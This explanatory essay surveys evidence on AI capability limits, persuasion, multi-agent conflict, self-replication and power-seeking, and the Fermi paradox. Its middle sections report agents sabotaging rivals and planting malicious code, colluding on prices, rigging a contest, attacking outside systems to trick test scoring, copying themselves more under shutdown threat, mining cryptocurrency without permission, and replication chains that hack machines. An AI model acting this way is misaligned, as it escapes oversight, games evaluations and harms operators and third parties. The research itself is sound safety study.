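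steps. If e is a thousandth of E, that is about 10 steps, because doubling ten times multiplies the error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would make it about 20 steps, and another thousandfold improvement about 30. Each thousandfold improvement buys only ten more steps. If the error doubled every two days, that would be 20 days of extra warning.

A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the equations and design better instruments, but each gain in accuracy would still extend its forecasts only a little. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the errors in their calculations grow much more slowly.

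Societies are also hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some people, while the AI manipulation of elections that many expected has not happened. These failures show how badly people predicted the effects of one technology, but not how much better a forecaster could do.

Slow experiments are another limit, as Kelly argued. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads and could not safely expand the tests quickly. Drug trials and tests of economic policies are slow for similar reasons. If a project needs eight months of thinking and four months of experiments, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will still take just over four months, so it will finish only about three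 times as fast.

A ruthless agent could avoid some of this delay by ignoring road deaths, but other delays would affect it as much as anyone. If it takes five years to see whether a drug prevents a disease, an experimenter who cares nothing for the patients still has to wait. Testing a hundred drugs at once would help, but not if each trial depends on the results of the one before.

Shortages of materials can also limit what intelligence achieves. An AI system that could quickly design a better power station would still need concrete, copper and land to build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that chip production or the expansion of the electricity grid, "rather than intelligence itself", might come to limit AI progress. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but its own work shows how a bottleneck can move from one task to another. In the first weeks of a security programme, its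 Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and the difficulty then became fixing them fast enough.

Intelligence can get more out of the same materials. For example, halving the number of chips a program needs is as useful as doubling the supply of chips. But those savings may only make something else run short sooner, as when a country doubles its useful computing power and might then have too few electricians.

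### Steering instead of predicting

Despite this, an agent can often keep control by correcting its course as it goes. A driver can cross a continent without predicting gusts of wind. Suppose again that an error doubles at every step, but the agent measures it each time and removes nine-tenths of it. An error of 1 grows to 2, and the correction cuts it to 0.2. That grows to 0.4, and the next correction cuts it to 0.04. Removing more than half the error at each step is enough to keep it from growing. New disturbances will stop it from reaching zero, but the agent never has to predict more than one step ahead.

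An agent can also change its surroundings so that it has less to predict. A farmer with a heated greenhouse doesn't need to know the date of the first frost. Grace imagines a series of better and better thermostats, starting with one that controls the heating and ending with one that renovates the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The last thermostat would not need to be much better at forecasting the weather.

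*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence that AI systems can steer well without predicting well. The researchers gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (margin of error about 1.2 to 4.4).

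Yet models were only moderately good at predicting how experiments would turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several of them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models did better than guessing that each score would equal the last one, but only by about half as much as a perfect forecaster could, given random variation. A model could still make progress by trying something, looking at the score and adjusting.

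Trial and error worked partly because scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the advantage of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. An agent that had to wait years to learn whether a policy had worked would get far less help from trial and error.

Events are also harder to control when an opponent is trying to push them in another direction. Frost doesn't adapt to get into a greenhouse, but a rival company might respond to every move an AI system makes. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. In contests like these, success depends on how far an agent is ahead of its opponents, so an AI system much cleverer than any human may gain little control if its opponents have systems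 almost as good.

### How broad AI had become by late 2026

Recent results make it hard to believe that AI's intelligence is only a bundle of narrow skills. If it were, a system that excelled at one kind of work would usually be mediocre at others.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the relevant field would typically need about a day or less to solve one, but few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with access to the web and programming tools, at an average cost of under $3 each, and solved 46 without the web. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then discovered that the mistake was in the expert's solution.

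This result is strong evidence against the idea that an AI system must be a narrow specialist, since the same model also writes software and holds conversations. Breadth varies between systems, though, and two models that anyone can download solved only 27 and 21 of the problems with web access. The models were also given the problems and did not have to choose them. Chandra and colleagues say that agents are poor at choosing interesting questions or switching to a better one midway, and that no agent working alone has made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. *PHYRD* (2026), which also tests whether models can extend a theory to new conditions, reports that the models' remaining failures involve missing arguments as well as algebra errors.

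Anthropic likewise says that its Claude models are much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them, but the gap may be closing. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done instead. Its best model's next step was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The test favours the models, because it includes only moments when the human chose badly. Good judgement is also difficult to define. In a separate test of taste in research proposals, Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with its answer key only 77 per cent of the time.

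The models in *TasteVal* combined and modified known methods but invented none. Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in the human experts' entries either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people given the same short deadline. The trends may be more informative. Since December 2025, the best models have doubled their efficiency with computing time about every three months, but they have doubled the quality of their final results only about every 15 months.

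### Two predictions about human limits

Kapoor and Narayanan made their view testable by naming two tasks at which they thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially against teams of forecasters. The other was persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *ai is not normal technology*, published in 2026, cited Forecasting Research Institute findings that language models already predicted better than the median member of the public. They still trailed "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, by about 20 per cent. That gap was roughly a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute projected that the models would catch up by mid-2027.

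If AI systems drew level with the best human forecasters, that would be consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, since two forecasters who had both reached the limit of what anyone could foresee would tie. It would be equally consistent with AI being about to overtake people. Later results should help to tell these apart, because the best human forecasters were probably close to the limit if AI systems stay level with them, but were not if the systems pull clearly ahead.

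The evidence on persuasion is more complicated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

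Kapoor and Narayanan had already said that donations are a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly. The LessWrong essay cites reports linking chatbots to suicides, but such cases do not show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a person. The prediction about self-interest therefore remains largely untested.

Another part of their argument has held up less well. They wrote that speed gives machines an advantage in games like chess but is irrelevant in most areas. In the first study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI may have been no better than a champion at choosing what to say, and may have won because it could say so much more. This offers little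 reassurance about control, since nobody outside an experiment has to slow an AI system down.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

The same systems can make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, without web access, wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible to solve. In the AI research tasks, the most successful human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which made it easier for the model to mistake luck for progress.

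Small errors matter more in long projects. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an agent that books flights and has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong at each of dozens of steps. If there are 50 steps, it gets through all of them without an error with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If an agent makes a mistake on 2 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.2 per cent per step, and it completes a task of about 50 steps roughly 90 per cent of the time. An agent that rarely checks its results is less likely to manage this, because it may build on a mistake for many steps before discovering it. Mistakes are also easier to repair on a computer, where a failed program can usually be run again, whereas a failed attempt to seize a power station would alert everyone who might prevent the next one.

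### From digital skill to physical control

All of these tests used text or code. They show that a single system can be good at many kinds of desk work, which is evidence against the claim that intelligence is always specialized. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could run a mine, repair a turbine or keep a chip factory supplied. Those jobs depend on machinery, slow feedback and practical knowledge that workers have never written down. An AI system may be able to do a very wide range of digital work and still depend entirely on people for its electricity.

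A system that could earn money, win arguments and design machines might not need to do physical work itself, because it could pay people to build the machines. It would first need access to a bank account and the freedom to make contracts, and people could withhold both. If they didn't, it could gain control of buildings and equipment well before anyone had built a capable robot. It could keep that control for as long as its contractors kept working and nobody with the authority to stop it saw a reason to.

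## What AI agents do when they compete or can copy themselves

Researchers can't yet test whether a superintelligence would take over, but they can give today's AI agents a chance to seize something small, such as a server, and record what they do. These agents are language models that can run programs and keep working without waiting for a person to reply. Other experiments test whether agents can copy themselves. Most of the agents that did so were following researchers' instructions, though news reports often treat the ability as evidence that agents choose to spread.

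### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. They could not all succeed, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

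Agents of every model soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. They also planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent, and some of this code copied itself.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, every agent accepted a truce, or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

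The 98 per cent figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because it counts only how each run ended. In some runs, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at getting along with others, and may use force sooner.

Agents tried to make peace by leaving written apologies, removing their malicious code, explaining the conflict and asking for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won and the other two gave up their assigned jobs, so the agents had settled the conflict peacefully but had decided for themselves whose instructions to follow.

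### Why the agents fought

This looks partly like what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents had different goals, yet they all tried to control the same server, because control would help with any of the three jobs. But Anthropic doesn't report any agent seizing machines unrelated to its job or gathering resources for later. The agents attacked whatever kept undoing their work, which looks more like defending a task than a general drive to expand.

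The agents also misread each other. When one agent found that another had undone its work, it assumed the other was hostile, though the other was only following a different instruction. Many fights ended once the agents realised this. But misunderstanding can't explain all of the fighting, because even an agent that understood the situation perfectly couldn't finish its job while the others were finishing theirs. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", but considered doing it anyway because an endless conflict would make the server unusable. Researchers could test how much of the fighting came from misunderstanding by telling the agents about each other at the start.

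The truces are harder to interpret. An agent that cared only about producing a Rust program would never give up while it had a good chance of winning, so the frequent truces suggest that the newer models also give weight to other things. However, a truce can also be good tactics, and the Rust agent that proposed the contest expected to win it.

### Many copies of one model

The copies here did not agree on their goal, contrary to Omohundro's expectation, because each had different instructions. An AI system that gets its goals from instructions would therefore have to give its copies the same instructions to be sure of their help.

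Copies of one model do tend to act alike, which can be harmful in itself. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that made requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. This could happen without any agent trying to take over the whole system. Each was trying to get its own jobs done, but together they left almost no capacity for anyone, including people who might have needed the system.

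Acting alike can also help agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, with each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

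A large group of copies is not necessarily as capable as a human organisation. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. Swarms of up to 80 agents also spent 12 hours building fantasy games, all of which were bad. These results weaken the argument that thousands of copies would work together like a society, although the Mythos 5 groups did far better than the others.

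Cooperation was more useful in a search for software flaws. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. But the team could search more widely, and in the parts of the programs that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computation.

### Copying on instruction

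In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, an early test of whether AI models can copy themselves. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the process into obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of the company that holds them, installing the model on other computers and keeping it running there. They gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored more than 50 per cent on 15 of the groups.

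That sounds more impressive than it is, because the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would score

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

or 52 per cent. The models also struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that they were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

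In May 2026, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that AI agents could break into a computer, install a working model there and have the new copy attack the next computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A year earlier, the figures for the two companies' leading models had been 6 per cent and zero, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

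However, Claude and GPT installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than themselves. The best Qwen model succeeded in copying itself a third of the time. At that rate, the number of copies would grow only if each one made more than three attempts on average before somebody removed it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which a Qwen model spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes each time.

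Palisade's researchers had told the agents to copy themselves, given them the tools and chosen target computers with deliberate security flaws. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that the largest models need too much computing power to spread this way. The files in Palisade's test totaled about 119 gigabytes, a transfer that a company monitoring its network might well notice. Watkins worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary hacking.

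Researchers at Anthropic then tested whether a model could run without large computers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a small model ran on eight of nine types of cheap hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another test, in which a somewhat larger model ran slowly on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Computers like these are much harder to find and switch off than a few data centres.

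The spreading took place on a simulated network of eight machines. Of the freely available models that Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. With notes from earlier copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Copies could therefore inherit useful knowledge, which is one of the conditions for selection, without any change to the model.

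The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software had started the agents, that they had been instructed to spread and that the target machines didn't require a login. He added that even this favourable experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". His criticism seems largely fair, because the models small enough for cheap devices couldn't complete the process, and the model that completed it did so on simulated devices. Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on a forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

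Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on such devices to take days to double. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become a million in about two months. Anthropic has so far found no fully uncontrolled program of this kind, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (凤凰网, 2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that some agents might end up with "their own ecological niches" on the internet. A population of agents running on badly protected televisions would have expanded, but it would be far from controlling what happens to everyone else.

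### Copying without instruction

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves when nobody had mentioned copying. Each agent ran as an online service. In one task, the agent received more requests than it could handle and had to bring its workload back to a healthy level, which it could do by starting more copies of the service. In a second task, an automatic process was shutting down copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available.

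The researchers counted the trials in which an agent made more copies than they judged necessary. Each model had ten trials at each task:

| Model | Too many copies when the service was busy | Too many copies when the service was shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b (without step-by-step reasoning) | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) | 0% | 70% |
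| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying, but their results don't suggest that models generally tend to multiply whatever the task. Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies every time in the first task and never in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4 did almost the reverse. The agents' instructions also didn't specify how many copies were enough. A human engineer might well start a few extra copies too if something kept shutting down a service they had to keep running.

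"Copying" was also quite limited for the Claude and OpenAI models, which stayed on their companies' computers. A new copy of the service sent its questions to the same model as before.

A further test of the first task is more worrying. When the researchers forbade agents to use the system's resources, o4-mini stopped making too many copies. When they kept the ban but added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made too many copies in 20 per cent of trials. The expansion view predicts a change in this direction, since the threat made the agent more willing to break a rule. But the 20 per cent was only two trials out of ten, and the two Claude models in this test never made too many copies under either version of the ban.

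### Resources that nobody asked for

Besides copying itself, an agent might expand by collecting money, computing power or access to systems that its task doesn't require. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is the clearest example here of an agent gathering a resource useful for many goals, although one incident isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is.

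In July 2026, agents taking an internal OpenAI security test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

*SysAdmin* (2026) measured how often leading models seek power without being told to. An AI judge flagged this in 1.82 per cent of runs. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to gain extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and resist being stopped. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flags they checked, so the true rate was probably below 1.82 per cent.

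A low rate is some evidence against the claim that today's agents seek power by default. The behaviour can still matter, because companies run agents an enormous number of times, and even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 cases in a million runs. Those cases would be more serious if the agents had blocked the people supervising them than if they had only given themselves unnecessary permissions.

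Reinforcement learning might make such behaviour more common, because it rewards a model for reaching a goal by whatever route works. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers had released from many stages of training. Each version answered the same 76 questions about situations such as shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

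The proportion that did was 25 per cent after the model had learned from examples, and 38 per cent after further training to prefer some answers over others. It peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may also be partly chance, because the figures just before and after it were 34 and 38 per cent, and a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. The later fall is more convincing because it continued over many stages. For a larger version of the model, the figure was also lower at the end of reinforcement learning (22 per cent) than after learning from examples (36 per cent).

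Alparslan and colleagues point out that the rewards were for correct answers in mathematics or programming, which give a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always encourage these behaviors, but we can infer little from it about an agent rewarded for running a business, where more money and computing power would help.

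The questions also measure what a model writes rather than what it does, and the model may only have become less likely to write such reasoning down. Some questions come close to requesting that reasoning. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and is asked about steps that people might not immediately notice.

### Telling expansion from task pursuit

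Most of these agents took control of something because it helped them finish a job or raise a score. The fights over the server support the expansion view's claim that agents with different goals will want some of the same things. But the view also predicts that a capable agent with lasting goals will gather resources for uses that have not yet arisen, and only the cryptocurrency case looks much like that.

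Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering agents extra computers and changing how useful those computers are. The explanations agree when the computers help with the present job but differ otherwise:

| Situation | An agent that only pursues its task | An agent that expands |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computers would help with the job | Takes them | Takes them |
| Extra computers would not help with the job | Leaves them | Takes them |
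| The job is finished | Gives them up | Keeps them |
| Another agent needs the spare computers | Lets it have them | Keeps them unless sharing brings a benefit |

Each test should have one version in which the agent is allowed to take the computers and another in which it is forbidden to. An agent that takes them only with permission may expand but still obey its owners. One that takes them despite a ban is more dangerous, even if it gives them back after finishing its job.

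The tests would need many runs. If an agent kept the computers in one run out of a hundred on average, researchers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 300 runs. An agent might also behave well because it recognised the test, so researchers would have to make the computers look like an ordinary part of its work.

The expansion view is mainly about agents with lasting goals, so if an agent's goal ended with a four-hour job, the agent could pass every test without providing evidence against that view. A fairer test would give an agent a goal that lasted for months, such as keeping a small business profitable, and let it decide how many resources to acquire. If it stopped once it had enough for the business, even when more were free and its owners allowed it to take them, that would count against the expansion view. If it kept accumulating resources, researchers could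 tell it that the business was closing and see whether it gave everything back.

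## What the absence of visible alien expansion shows

In 1950, over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?", meaning aliens. He never published anything on the subject. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling out, in 1975, the paradox that people expect intelligent life to be common but see no evidence of it. Robert Gray argues that people have misunderstood Fermi and that there is no paradox, according to the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams (2015).

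The galaxy is old enough for a civilisation to have crossed it already. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that most estimates of the time needed to settle the Milky Way are around ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. They also cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. If advanced intelligence arose often and always expanded, we should probably see its effects. Those who think expansion is inevitable can answer that such intelligence is rare, or that its expansion has not yet reached us in a form we would notice.

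### How cheaply one civilisation could spread

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the absence of visible aliens harder to explain, because it argues that they could also have reached us from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a civilisation that surrounds its star with solar collectors and uses the energy to launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. Nobody can build these machines yet, but they consider only what known physics allows, and assume that engineers will eventually match whatever nature does. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns, so they allow 30 grams for the part of the probe that copies itself.

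Material for the collectors would come from Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels would power machines that dig up rock, turn it into more collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors would beam back power for more digging. Because growth would be exponential, the whole planet would be used up in about 31 years, even if each batch took five years to make and put in place.

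One of their probes brakes with nuclear fusion rockets. It weighs 15 tonnes at launch, travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light and could reach any of about 760 million galaxies. Sending two to each galaxy, in case one hits a speck of dust, takes about 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the collectors turn a third of this into useful power and the launchers waste half of that, the launch takes

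1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds

or six hours of the Sun's output. With a copying machine of 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, it would take 11,400 years, which is still very short by astronomical standards.

Aliens in other galaxies could also have sent probes to ours. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million.

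Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If there were ten times as many large dust particles between galaxies, probes would have trouble getting beyond our Local Group. But that still wouldn't explain why we see no sign of alien settlement in the Milky Way, which a civilisation could settle at much lower speeds.

They don't assume that everyone in a civilisation would want to expand. Once energy was cheap enough, a religious sect or a group of fugitives could launch its own probes. A government that wanted to prevent this might have to reach the other galaxies first, even if it had no use for them. This is the same reasoning as instrumental convergence, with control of distant space as the instrumental goal.

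### Why a few expanders could fill space

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arise and 999 never leave their own star. If the other one settles a million stars, it will hold 99.9 per cent of occupied stars. What most civilisations want may therefore have little effect on who controls most of space.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models such exceptions, which it calls "grabby" civilisations. These expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control and stop only when they meet one another. Hanson and colleagues argue that selection on Earth has often favoured species and cultures that moved into empty territory, whatever their members wanted. Armstrong and Sandberg expect less selection of this kind in space, because a civilisation that fired probes directly at distant galaxies would need only two or three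 generations of colonies. But a single determined civilisation could fill space without such selection.

The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | What it describes | What Hanson and colleagues fit it to |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time | The number of "hard steps" in the history of life on earth |
| Timescale | When grabby civilisations start to appear | Today's date, assuming that humans are about as likely as anyone to start one soon |
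| Speed | How fast they expand | The fact that we don't see any |

A hard step is one that usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life has to get through n hard steps, its chance of doing so in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate of n = 6, a planet that lasts twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Most stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future, and humans seem to have arrived strangely early. In the model, this is because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no unoccupied space where new civilisations could evolve later.

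The faster a civilisation expands, the less time we have to see it before it arrives. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at three-quarters of the speed of light would become visible to us after a billion years and arrive about 330 million years later. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would be visible for nine billion years before it arrived. Because we see no grabby civilisations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

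This shows that the expansion view is consistent with an empty sky, but it is not evidence for the view, because the model assumes that some civilisations expand and the empty sky is used to estimate how fast. The number of hard steps is also in dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of something like humans may have been more predictable than the model implies. If there were few or no hard steps, our early arrival would need less explaining.

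Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could spread without using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy, in which case most searches would miss them. It favours looking for alien objects closer to Earth, such as in photographs of the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

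Hanson and colleagues also calculate that stay-at-home civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect even one other civilisation in the history of our galaxy. If their model is right, anyone who expects to find neighbours should also think that civilisations almost never expand.

### Reasons a civilisation might not spread

Some writers think that civilisations are common but do not last or do not spread. The usual objection is that one exception would be enough to fill the sky. Its force depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance of expanding. If 1,000 have arisen within reach of us, the chance that none expanded is

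0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

but if only ten have arisen, it is about 90 per cent. An explanation has to work almost without exception only if civilisations are common.

*Permanence* (2005), an essay by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, examines an idea from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel of the same name. In the novel, intelligence is an adaptation like any other, and species lose it once it stops being useful. The skills a species fully masters become instinct, as throwing stones did for humans, until the species no longer needs to think. One character points out that people could live in a crocodile's swamp with enough machinery, but a war or breakdown would eventually stop the machines, while crocodiles need only swim and eat. Over millions of years, the descendants of every starfaring species become animals adapted to their own planets.

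This idea takes the niche view's claim that the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks only in some environments and applies it to whole civilisations. It could explain the silence even if aliens once settled many planets, because their descendants would no longer build anything we could detect. But every such civilisation would have to lose its intelligence. Ćirković, who does not endorse the idea, says a civilisation could protect itself with layers of safeguards, each taking over if the one before it failed. It might also launch self-copying probes long before its descendants lost their intelligence.

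Ćirković argues for a different explanation in *Against the Empire* (2008). He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads across the stars, with a "city-state", which stays near home and uses its resources ever more efficiently. He expects advanced civilisations to consist of machines or uploaded minds, which would not inherit the biological urge to have many children and fill new territory. Distant colonies would also be slow to communicate with, and conquering inhabited ones would take a lot of resources. A city-state would not soon run short of energy, because the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much as fusion, which turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy. It would also be hard to see from far away because it would waste little energy.

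The argument about biological urges is close to Zador and LeCun's about dominance. Under either argument, Omohundro's chess robot would still have a use for more resources. Ćirković mentions a proposal that city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. To do this reliably, though, they might need machines throughout the galaxy, which would itself be a quiet form of expansion. He admits that the empty sky gives his view only "weak probabilistic support".

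Civilisations might also be forced to limit their growth. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that none can sustain exponential growth, so those that last grow more slowly. To leave most of the galaxy unoccupied, they would have to grow very slowly. Even a civilisation that doubled its number of stars only once every ten million years could fill the galaxy in 370 million years, since going from one star to 100 billion takes 37 doublings. If it instead added one star every thousand years, it would have only ten million after ten billion years, or one in every 10,000.

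Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest why a civilisation's growth might end. As cities grow, their energy use and productivity rise faster than their size, which can accelerate growth. Suppose a city's first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on. An infinite number of doublings would then fit into 200 years. Since that is impossible, the city will face a crisis unless some innovation resets its growth, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett think that a civilisation joined into one planet-wide city would eventually fail to keep up and would collapse, unless it saw the danger and chose stability over growth. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a published reply, argues that Wong and Bartlett underestimate the chance that a civilisation would reorganise itself and continue to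 grow.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that even if every civilisation had to limit its own growth, the galaxy could still fill up with small, sustainable ones. It adds that limits to growth explain why we see no alien expansion only if no civilisation ever manages to send out a single colony ship, or if all the lasting ones refuse to forever. This argument seems decisive if there have been thousands of civilisations within reach, but not if there have been only a few.

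### Whether anyone else is there

Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from overconfidence about how many civilisations to expect. People usually estimate the number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life and the average lifetime of a civilisation. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor.

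Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up case of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor could be anywhere in its range, several may be small at once, and the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time.

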